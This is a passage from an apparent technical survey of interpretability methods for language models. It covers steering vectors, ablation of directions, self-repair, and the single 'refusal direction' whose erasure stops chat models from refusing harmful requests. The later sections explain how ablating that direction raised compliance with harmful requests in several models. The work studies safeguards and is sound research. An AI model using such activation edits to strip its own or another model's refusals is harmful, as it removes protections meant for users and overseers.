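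In Llama, the translation function vector was the only one of the equally large directions that had a clear effect, so size alone can't explain its success. In Qwen, the translation vector produced past tenses at least as well as the past-tense vector did. Perhaps any large, structured push makes Qwen rely less on the misleading examples. Models can partly infer the task from shuffled prompts without any edit (GPT-J gets 39% right), so an edit may help without supplying the whole task.

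The one-layer copy may have failed because it comes before the heads that supply the function vectors have written anything to the last token. Those heads are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the intervention is at layers 7 and 8. The model's natural activation at layer 7 may therefore contain little of the task signal that the vector provides. When the heads do write to the last token in the patched run, they read the shuffled examples, which are still in the prompt.

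Earlier experiments that used a better layer had succeeded. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the last token's activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. With the best middle layer for each model, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10–20% without the patch. In three tests where the receiving prompt had examples of a different task, the model still performed the copied task 77–95% of the time.

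The effect of patching an activation depends on its token position as well as its layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that activations from the colon just before an answer could transfer a task to a new prompt. Activations from most other formatting tokens could not, although linear classifiers could identify the task at all these positions. Even at the colon, patching recovered less than half of the model's accuracy on two counting tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may require the model to track information that it doesn't condense into one activation.

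A natural activation can be sufficient at one site and useless at another. Shih and colleagues found that steering can work well even at a site where the natural activation is useless, so the best layer for steering may not be where the model normally represents the task.

The sizes also depend on the multiplier and on which two inputs are compared to define the natural change, so "natural size" means little unless those inputs are stated. Shih and colleagues multiplied the function vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Without multiplication, the vectors would have been about 5 and 2.6 times the natural change. Nadaf steered successfully with multipliers between 0.5 and 5, reaching 88% accuracy on capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 4. But those vectors came from comparing prompts with fifteen examples to prompts with none, which is a much bigger difference than shuffling the answers.

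Unnatural activations aren't necessarily misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats only some departures from the natural distribution as harmful, and uses a training penalty to keep edited activations closer to it. The risk of a misleading result is clearest when a large push moves an activation past a threshold that no natural input crosses.

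### Does the push turn into something lasting?

Steering might begin as an unnatural change to the activations that later layers convert into a normal task state. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had already produced a self-sustaining state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. They tested 14 vectors that steered well, seven in each model, on four word tasks. Subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless it was done late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By those layers, comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer, so the effect's survival there is not good evidence of a task state.

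Subtracting the added vector cleanly undoes the push only if the vector is still present. If the layers in between have already written its negative to the residual stream, subtracting it again would push the activation just as far in the opposite direction, which might destroy a genuine task state. The result therefore neither supports the idea of quick conversion nor rules it out.

Another test used arbitrary labels for the answers and switched which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. Part of the steering effect stayed with the same printed label after the switch, and the part that depended on the assignment favored the wrong answer in both models. Like the vectors that followed letters in multiple-choice questions, these steering vectors did not carry an abstract signal for "correct answer".

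The comparison with natural activations used only one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues had picked because steering worked well there. The task, layer and steering strength all differed between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast in their results may not be due to the models themselves.

### A "truth" subspace that tracks the model's opinion

An edit can also produce correct answers without changing anything that represents correctness. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) used distributed alignment search to look for "arithmetic truth" in three language models verifying arithmetic. It found a subspace where interventions could turn wrong predictions into right ones. By the usual standard for sufficiency, this subspace would count as the model's representation of arithmetic truth.

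However, a classifier trained on the subspace to recover the true answer did no better than chance on held-out samples, while one trained to recover the model's own prediction was always right. So the subspace represented what the model was about to say. If a task has only two possible answers, this is enough to explain the corrections, because reversing a wrong prediction always gives the right one.

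The classifier's chance performance on the truth is informative about the subspace, but it also means that right and wrong predictions were about equally common in the held-out samples. If the model's predictions had usually been correct, a classifier could have done well on the truth just by recovering the prediction. Using such samples is a sensible way to separate truth from prediction, since the two coincide whenever the model is right.

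The true answer may be represented elsewhere. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers improved, and the computation that improved them bypassed the subspace. In a different setting, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could recover the first digit of the true sum from a model's deeper layers even when its answer was wrong. They could not recover it from earlier layers, although the numbers to be added were already readable there. This suggests that the classifiers weren't doing the addition themselves.

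Comparing a learned subspace with random ones is a common safeguard, but it would not have caught this mistake. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), for example, reports only how far the effect of a learned subspace exceeds that of random ones, to guard against a method that can fit almost anything. The "truth" subspace would pass this test because it does control the answer. It is mislabeled, and detecting that requires cases where the proposed meaning and the output differ.

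Conversely, a direction can track correctness without being useful for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that require search and backtracking. They found directions that indicated whether the model's reasoning was on the right track, but changing the activation along them did not consistently improve it.

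### Pushing an output and setting a state

Matching a signal's natural size is not enough to establish that steering sets a state the model computes from. In the flattering model with thirty MLPs, adding 3r recreates the natural signal exactly, but the only head that reads r just promotes words of praise. Adding 3r would therefore not make the model answer "yes" when asked whether the user had stated an opinion, and it would still produce praise if a prompt told the model to criticize every opinion.

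A vector that set the state "the user has stated an opinion" would have different effects in these cases, each appropriate to the request. The way to test for this is to keep the edit fixed and vary what the model has to do next, as Shih and colleagues did by swapping moves. A large change in one kind of output, even a reliable one, isn't enough to show that the vector sets such a state. An edit can pass the test even if it looks unnatural, because what matters is how later computation uses it.

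The main obstacle for most behaviors is that no one can write down the correct continuation for every edited value. To get around this, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, propose letting a hidden state form, choosing at random what the model has to do next, and comparing states by the responses that follow. Two states that give the same answer now may still differ in what they support later. In a blind test on 16 models built with known structures, the method identified 14 correctly. It wrongly found a shared, reusable state in one of the 12 models that lacked one. As Ma and colleagues stress, such a finding applies only to the kinds of operations tested, so a state that later computation uses correctly for those operations could still fail on a new kind.

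## Removing a direction, and why a behavior may survive or vanish for the wrong reason

A steering vector can pass every test described so far and still be only one of several ways to produce a behavior. To find out whether the behavior depends on the vector's direction, researchers erase, or ablate, that direction and see whether the behavior stops. Wang and colleagues treat adding a vector as a test of sufficiency but describe ablation only as complementary evidence of necessity. They are right to be cautious, since a behavior can survive the loss of a direction that normally helps produce it, or stop only because the ablation damaged something else.

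### What to erase, where, and what to compare it with

Directional ablation sets r·h to zero, but zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose r·h is about 6 on prompts where a behavior occurs and about 2 on prompts where it does not. Erasing r gives both kinds of prompt a value of 0, which is lower than either normally has. An alternative is to replace r·h with a typical value c:

h → h − (r·h − c)r

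Setting c = 2 makes the prompts that normally trigger the behavior resemble the others along r, and hardly changes the others. If the behavior stops with c = 0 but continues with c = 2, it probably stopped because the value was unusually low, not because the signal was lost.

The result can also depend on the layer at which r is erased. In the imaginary model where thirty MLPs each add 0.1 along r, suppose a head in layer 32 makes the model praise the user if r·h is at least 2. Erasing r once, after layer 10, removes the contributions of the first ten MLPs, but the other twenty bring r·h back up to 2 and the praise continues. Erasing r one layer later leaves r·h at only 1.9, and the praise stops. Erasing r at every layer avoids this problem but assumes that r represents the same thing throughout the network. If early layers use r for something unrelated, the ablation removes that too.

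Erasing several directions one after another works only if they are orthogonal. Let r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 5). Erasing r₁ leaves (0, 5), and then erasing r₂ leaves (−2.4, 1.8), so the second step puts back a component of −2.4 along r₁. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the projection onto the whole subspace at once, which leaves (0, 0) here.

Erasing any direction might disturb a model, so researchers usually repeat the ablation with a random direction. If the behavior stops only when they erase the chosen direction, general disturbance is a less likely explanation.

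### A direction that carries most of a behavior

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a fairly clean positive result. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests for something with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. It asked a clarifying question instead of answering 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute the difference in mean activations between those that led to a clarifying question and those that did not, at layer 40 of 80 and the last token before the response, and kept the other half as the test set.

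Steering with this vector changed the behavior smoothly. At seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model asked for clarification on 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of the test requests. The rate without steering was 40%. The largest vector added was about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

Jalal-Kamali then erased the direction at all 80 layers. The number of responses that asked a clarifying question fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, with 14 changing from a question to an answer and 2 changing the other way. When the two halves of the data switched roles, the number fell from 23 to 5, and all 18 changes were from a question to an answer. Erasing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

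The random direction is a weaker control here than it would be for steering. Researchers can scale a random steering vector to the length of the real one, but when they erase a direction, the size of the change depends on how far the activation extends along it. These activations have 8,192 dimensions and a typical length of 12.1, so erasing a random direction would remove a component of length only about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13. Erasing the fitted direction probably removes much more. Jalal-Kamali points out that the random ablation did have an effect, changing the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. But once a tiny change alters one word, the rest of the response can differ too. A better control would be an unrelated direction along which activations extend as far as they do along the fitted one.

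The 9 and 5 surviving cases show that the model can ask for clarification without this direction. The model may have another route to the same behavior, or the estimated direction may have been slightly off. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. If their errors were independent, each had a cosine of about 0.9 with the true direction, and erasing either would leave about 18% of the signal along the true one. That could be enough to produce the behavior in cases where the signal was unusually strong. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether the surviving cases had the largest values of r·h before the ablation. If their values were ordinary, a second route would be more likely.

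Another check is to train a new classifier on the ablated activations, which can reveal information that the ablation left behind. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), erasing the direction that a linear classifier used to read a model's state reduced accuracy more than erasing any of 200 control directions, but the information was still present. Testing the old classifier cannot show this, because the ablation has removed the only direction it reads.

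### Directions that detect and steer but do not suppress

A 2026 LessWrong post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, distinguishes between using a direction to detect a behavior, to steer it, and to silence it by erasing the direction. The post tests refusal and sycophancy with two kinds of direction, differences in means and the weights of a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier). Steering worked in every case, but erasing the direction often failed to silence the behavior.

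| Model and behavior | Erasing the difference in means | Erasing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | suppressed it | suppressed it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | raised it by 3 points | suppressed it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | suppressed it | no clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | did not suppress it | did not suppress it at three of four checkpoints |

The post's explanation is that a difference in means mixes the direction that causes the behavior with a correlate, such as formality or length:

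v = (causal part) + (correlated part)

For example, suppose an activation's first coordinate causes refusal and its second records formality. If harmful prompts average (1, 3) and harmless ones average (0, 0), the difference is v = (1, 3), which mostly measures formality. An informal harmful prompt has the activation (1, 0). Erasing v from it leaves (0.9, −0.3), so the coordinate that causes refusal keeps 90% of its value.

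This cannot be the whole explanation. Erasing v from a typical harmful prompt, (1, 3), leaves (0, 0), the same as a typical harmless prompt. In general, erasing a difference in means at the site where it was measured makes the two groups' averages identical in every coordinate, including the causal one. For refusals to survive, the correlate has to vary between prompts, or differ between the token where it was measured and the tokens where it is ablated. The post includes no test to distinguish these possibilities.

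There is some support for the idea of a correlate. In Gemma 2, the author first removed the direction along which activations varied most within each group, then recomputed the difference in means. The new vector had a cosine of 0.54 with the old one, and erasing it lowered refusals by 17 points. Correlates can also fool detectors. *The Illusion of Intent* studied linear classifiers that detected malicious requests almost perfectly. After researchers removed the most predictive words, the classifiers' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

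The post claims results for four model families but lists them for only three. It also says that every direction detected its behavior with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it lists 0.49 for Mistral's difference-in-means direction, so this is not a case of detection without suppression. The 3-point rise in Gemma could be noise.

The post proposes choosing between the original and corrected vectors by their cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.80. This rule reportedly found all 17 directions that could suppress a behavior and flagged the other 5 cases, but the author chose the threshold using the same data. The author acknowledges that suppression could also fail because later layers compensate.

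The correlate does not explain why logistic regression failed for sycophancy in Llama 3, since the correction made no difference to the vector there. A different problem can affect classifiers. Suppose a behavior adds s to the first coordinate, while unrelated variation adds 3n to the first and n to the second:

h = (s + 3n, n)

The direction (1, −3) detects the behavior perfectly, because its dot product with the activation (s + 3n, n) is (s + 3n) − 3n = s. But erasing this direction leaves (0.9s + 3n, 0.3s + n), so a later component that reads the first coordinate still receives 90% of the signal. Steering along (1, −3) raises the first coordinate, so steering strongly enough will produce the behavior. A direction can therefore detect a behavior perfectly and steer it, even though erasing that direction barely suppresses the behavior. The difference in means is along (1, 0), and erasing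 that direction removes s completely.

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found this pattern in real models. It compared the difference in means with a direction from linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Like the classifier in the example, LDA discounts directions along which activations vary for unrelated reasons. In Gemma-2-9B, the LDA direction distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.71 for the difference in means. But it was the least effective direction to ablate in that comparison, apart from a random one. In Qwen2.5-7B, erasing the difference in means raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 12% to 51%, while erasing the LDA direction raised it only to 24%.

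Compensation by later layers cannot explain this result, because Dang and Ngo edited the activation after the last layer. Only the final rescaling and the matrix W come after that point, and the effect of the ablation is easy to write down. Ignoring the rescaling, which does not change which token ranks highest,

W(h − (r·h)r) = Wh − (r·h)Wr

The ablation subtracts (r·h)Wr from the logits, where Wr is a fixed list of numbers. Using this formula, Dang and Ngo correctly predicted the first token after ablation on 96.1% of prompts. Removing a direction can suppress refusal only if Wr gives high scores to tokens that begin refusals. The most discriminative direction mostly affected unrelated tokens, because its training did not reward it for affecting those that begin refusals.

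### When other components compensate

In most experiments the ablation comes earlier, and later components can change what they contribute in response. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes this in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's "backup name mover heads" start copying the name to the output when researchers disable the heads that normally copy it.

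McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. They then measured each later layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through any other component. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect. Late MLPs that normally lowered the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

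One early theory was that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, teaches models to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the research to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a component's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

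Part of the recovery comes from the rescaling before the logits, without involving any other component. Ablating a useful head tends to shorten the final activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the activation becomes 2% shorter and the remaining components supply a logit of 15, rescaling adds about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide.

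Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the neuron has not taken over the head's function.

The backup heads may not be dedicated backups either. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names on some ordinary text. In the original task, the backup heads began copying names when given the same input activations as the usual name-copying heads, which is equivalent to disabling every component in between. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and that the earlier heads normally remove this signal after copying the name.

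### Compensation as a standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They say that the opposition an ablation appears to release was already present before the ablation, and that nothing switches on to replace the lost component.

They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons with an especially large effect on the verdict. Swapping these neurons' activations between the two statements in a pair reduced the combined margin in favor of the correct verdicts by 52.7–56.6%.

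Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core neurons carry about half of the effect, which seems too high. If these neurons carried the entire signal, swapping them would reverse the verdict and reduce the margin by 200%. The measured reduction of 53–57% therefore means that they carry a little over a quarter of the signal, assuming contributions to the margin add up. That is still a large share for one or two neurons.

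Instead of just removing the core neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then corresponds to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favors neither verdict, and −1 sets it to the partner's activation.

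Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation on the true statement has a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the neuron's signal for "false" becomes twice as strong as normal. Zero ablation therefore pushes both statements toward "false" instead of removing the signal. The same arithmetic applies to erasing a direction r when r·h is normally 6 or 2.

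Replacing the neuron's activation with its average (mean ablation) usually gives a dose near 0. But when a and a′ are close together, an average even slightly off their midpoint gives a large dose. Mean ablation gave a dose outside the natural range of −1 to +1 on 40% of the pairs for one of GPT-2 small's name-copying heads, and on 8% for another head.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Within the natural range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

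E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core neurons are at the midpoint, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the core neurons' signal. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 logits and γ is −0.398 logits.

| Core neurons | Dose λ | Contribution of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1 | −0.791 |
| At the midpoint | 0 | −0.393 |
| Swapped with the partner | −1 | +0.005 |

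The neuron normally works against the correct verdict. Removing the core neurons' signal reduces this opposition by 0.398 logits, and the verdict partly recovers. The straight line suggests that the neuron responds gradually. If it switched on only after the core signal was lost, the line would be flat and then rise. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the neuron had responded to the damage.

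Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance in contributions at +½ and −½, depending on the model. The size of γ was also related to how closely the later component's input weights matched what the core neurons write, as expected if the connection is a permanent part of the network. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads in the name-copying circuit fit the law, all with negative slopes, and five of them were supposed backup heads.

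A component with a negative slope can still normally support the answer. For an attention-head direction in layer 22 of Mistral, own is +0.302 and γ is −0.083. It contributes 0.219 to the correct verdict normally and 0.302 when the core neurons are at the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues would describe the core's influence on this direction as constant opposition. But the direction could equally be called a backup that helps more as the core signal weakens. The law is therefore good evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that none of them is a backup.

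The evidence is also narrow, because the main experiments used one kind of question and measured a single output token. Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the later directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes may be unusual. A slightly curved line fits better than a straight one, and the law no longer holds at doses beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may have almost no connection to the core neurons until an ablation switches them on.

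### What compensation means for necessity

The same ablation supports different conclusions under the two accounts. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and the rest of the network, apart from one later component, adds 5. In one network, the later component subtracts 2 whenever the early one is active, while in another it adds 2 only when the early one is missing.

| Logit of the right answer | Standing opposition | Backup |
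|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6 | 8 |
| Early component removed | 5 | 7 |
| Later component removed | 8 | 8 |
| Both removed | 5 | 5 |

Removing the early component lowers the output by 1 in both networks, although the component adds 3 directly. With standing opposition, 1 is the right measure of how much the output depends on the early component, because the later component always cancels the other 2. Measuring only the early component's direct effect overstates its importance.

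With a backup, the early component normally supplies all 3. The small effect of removing it alone is misleading in a different way, because either component is enough, as in an OR gate. Removing both causes a drop of 3. Anyone trying to delete the behavior would therefore have to find the backup too. It would also be wrong to dismiss the early component when explaining what normally produces the behavior.

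The last two rows of the table are therefore the informative ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this to find backups. It removes the main circuit for a task, then looks for components that mattered little before the removal but matter a great deal after it. On this view, a full explanation of a behavior has to include how the network produces it both before and after damage.

Compensation also limits what a failed directional ablation can prove. Even erasing r at every layer does not stop later components from producing the same behavior through another direction. If the behavior survives, the model can produce it without r, but it may still use r when r is intact. To test this, one could measure how later components' contributions change as r·h moves gradually from its normal value to its value on prompts without the behavior.

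### When the behavior stops for the wrong reason

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a behavior depended on a direction because it stopped after the ablation. In the simplest case, the behavior stopped because the ablation broke the model. When Dang and Ngo erased the difference in means for refusal after the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, half of the outputs collapsed into repetitions such as "Here Here Here". Those outputs contain no refusals because the model no longer produced coherent text.

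Automatic scoring can hide the fact that outputs have collapsed. One standard safety classifier rated 1.7% of the collapsed outputs harmful, and another rated 98.3% harmful. The second classifier rated 65% of all responses after the ablation harmful, but only 16% when the collapsed outputs were excluded.

The collapse happened because the erased direction overlapped with a large component that nearly all activations share. A difference in means cancels a shared component only if its average is the same in both groups. Suppose every activation has about 50 in its first coordinate, while the second is 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The correct direction is (0, 1), but if the first coordinate's average differs slightly between the groups, the estimate could be (0.3, 0.954).

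| Prompt | Original activation | After erasing the estimate | After erasing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (50, 5) | (44.1, −13.9) | (50, 0) |
| Harmless | (50, 0) | (45.5, −14.3) | (50, 0) |

Erasing the estimated direction pushes the second coordinate far below its natural range, even on the harmless prompt, where there was nothing to remove. Here the ablation amounts to steering, because it subtracts nearly the same large vector from every activation. If the behavior stops, this shows that a strong push can stop it, not that the behavior depends on the direction.

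Dang and Ngo's correction, centered ablation, removes the shared component from the direction before erasing it. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the share of collapsed outputs from 50% to 1% and the share of substantially altered ordinary answers from 73% to 33%. The correction made little difference in models where the original direction hardly overlapped with the shared component. They tested it only after the last layer, so it may work differently elsewhere. But anyone can check for the problem at any layer by measuring r·h on ordinary prompts. If r·h is far from zero, replacing it with its ordinary value is a fairer test than erasing it.

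Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to check for such damage. In Gemma-2-2B, the uncorrected ablation substantially changed 88% of ordinary answers but shifted accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.7 points. The model answers MMLU questions by choosing one of four letters, so the test reveals little about changes in wording. But a judge model usually did not rate the changed answers as worse, so a different answer does not necessarily mean damage.

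Ablating a direction can also leave a model fluent but remove something that many behaviors share. Jalal-Kamali's direction might represent how ambiguous a request is rather than a decision to ask for clarification. To test how well the prompts alone could predict that decision, Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question. Its balanced accuracy at predicting whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask for clarification was 72%, compared with up to 87% for a classifier trained on the larger model's own activations. Some of the information in the direction is therefore probably about the prompt.

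If the direction represents ambiguity, clarifying questions depend on it, but so might other responses to unclear requests, such as listing several interpretations or stating an assumption before answering. Testing the ablated model on those responses would show whether they do. If they disappear along with the clarifying questions, the direction represents an input to all of them, but it is more likely to be specific to asking if only the questions disappear.

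## Refusal, which can be both induced and suppressed along one direction

Refusal is probably the strongest candidate for a localized behavior. In many chat models, adding one vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing the same direction stops it from refusing harmful ones. Few other behaviors have passed both tests so clearly. But finding the direction was easier than finding the components that write along it.

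### Six attention heads in Llama 2

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) gave Llama-2-7b-chat 16 harmful requests like "Tell me how to make a bomb" and 16 harmless ones like "Tell me how to make a pie". They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Then they copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones, one layer and token position at a time.

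As expected, patching raised the refusal score at the word "pie" in early layers and at the last position in late layers. The first effectively replaces "pie" with "bomb" in the request, and the second copies the answer. But patching also raised the score at a formatting token just after the request, in layers 5 to 15. Copying the layer 9 activation there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie and call pies harmful or illegal, so the patch had transferred the harmfulness of the bomb request without its topic.

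Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of the model's 1,024 heads stood out. When Arditi and Obeso patched only those six at the formatting token, the model offered to help with the pie but declined to give a recipe involving drugs or underage labor. They had to double the heads' contributions before the model said that it could not fulfill the request, and it still gave some general tips about pies.

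The six heads therefore seem to be enough to produce a refusal, at least at twice their normal strength. Noising gave a different result. On harmful requests, the model still refused strongly after Arditi and Obeso replaced the six heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless request, and also after they ablated the heads. They concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal too, as with the inputs of an OR gate. (Both conclusions rest on sample responses, not on refusal rates over many prompts.)

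For each head, they also subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average output on harmful ones. The six differences pointed in similar directions, so they averaged the differences into one vector. Adding this vector in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing a harmful request, although removing the heads had not. This is probably because other components also add to the same direction, and subtracting a long enough vector cancels their contributions too.

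### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in 13 chat models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the same kind of candidate vectors as Cheng and colleagues, one for each combination of layer and token position after the request.

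They then chose one vector per model. Among the candidates that met three conditions, they took the one whose ablation reduced refusals most on a separate set of harmful requests:

- Adding the vector had to make refusal the likelier response to harmless requests, on average.
- Erasing its direction had to leave predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.
- The vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

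The last condition was meant to exclude directions that simply promote the opening words of a refusal, such as "I".

Erasing the chosen direction at every layer and token position greatly reduced refusals on 100 new harmful requests. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse when tested on 100 new harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

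This is better evidence than most steering results, partly because of the size of the push. They added the difference in means without enlarging it. At the layer and token position where they had measured the vector, this moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. (They added it at every other token position too, where it may not have been natural.)

The ablation also seemed to do little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each family, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems with written solutions, changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because the test covers topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies and stereotypes.

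Arditi and colleagues selected each vector because it worked in both tests, so their results do not show that a typical difference in means would pass both. They call the study an existence proof. Since they evaluated the selected vectors on new prompts, the results do establish that these models have a direction that works in both tests.

### How the direction can matter more than the heads

The six heads were dispensable in the same Llama 2 model where refusal depended on a single direction. Both findings can be true if several sets of components write along that direction, r. Suppose the model refuses whenever r·h is at least 3. On a harmful request, the six heads add 2 to r·h and other components add 6. On a harmless request, no component writes along r.

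| Request and intervention | r·h | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 8 | yes |
| Harmful, six heads ablated | 6 | yes |
| Harmless, six heads patched in | 2 | no |
| Harmless, six heads patched in at double strength | 4 | yes |
| Harmful, r erased | 0 | no |

Ablating the heads removes a quarter of the signal, while erasing r removes all of it, whichever components wrote it. If other components compensate for the missing heads, the ablation would have even less effect.

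There is direct evidence that several components write to the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues measured how far each component's output extended along this direction. The eight attention heads with the largest contributions were in layers 10, 12, 13 and 14.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the components whose contributions along r affect behavior. Erasing r from the residual stream removes every component's contribution at once, so they instead erased it from the outputs of chosen attention layers and MLPs before those outputs entered the stream. They started with every component before the layer that r came from, then repeatedly dropped from this set the one that seemed to matter least.

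In the four models they tested, this left 10 to 13 components, or 28–48% of those available. Erasing r from these components alone had 88–101% of the effect of erasing it from the whole stream. Erasing r from only the other components had 2% of that effect in Gemma 2 2B, 3% in Phi-4-mini, 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3 4B.

These figures probably exaggerate how concentrated the writing is. On average, the selected components supplied only 50–63% of the difference along r between harmful and harmless requests, and the others supplied the rest. A threshold would explain why the two groups affected behavior so differently, because removing a little over half of the signal would take it below the threshold and removing a little under half would not.

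Each of these components is also an entire attention layer or MLP. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the contributions of individual heads to the refusal signal in OLMo-3-7B. The top ten accounted for 45% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs contributed 38% of the total signal. Erasing the one direction was again enough to remove refusals, reducing the rate from 25% to zero, even though dozens of heads wrote along it.

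The location of the components that write to the refusal direction also differs between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studied a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to missing knowledge. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the heads most aligned with this direction were in the last fifth of the layers, while in a Gemma model they were spread over roughly the first 60%. In all three models, ablating the top five heads reduced activation along the direction more than ablating random heads did. This measure avoids the threshold problem, but it doesn't show whether the models stopped refusing.

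Siu and colleagues also found a less clear-cut case, in Phi-4-mini, than those of Arditi and colleagues. Erasing r from all the earlier components lowered accuracy by 22 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 28 points on GSM8K. When they erased r only from the selected components, and only in the coordinates where it was largest, accuracy fell by at most 2 points on either test. The direction therefore carried something besides refusal in that model, but the loss of accuracy did not cause the refusals to stop, because the restricted erasure stopped them too.

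### Skipping the "master" layer

Several layers evidently write along r, but one experiment that seems to support this does not. Posted online in July 2026, it used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Layer 12 was the best single layer at which to erase a difference in means, so the author called it the "master" layer. The experiment compared three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful requests:

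| Ablation | Requests not refused | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction erased at every layer | 97 | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction erased at that layer | 97 | −0.98 |
| The same, but with layer 12 left alone | 98 | −0.96 |

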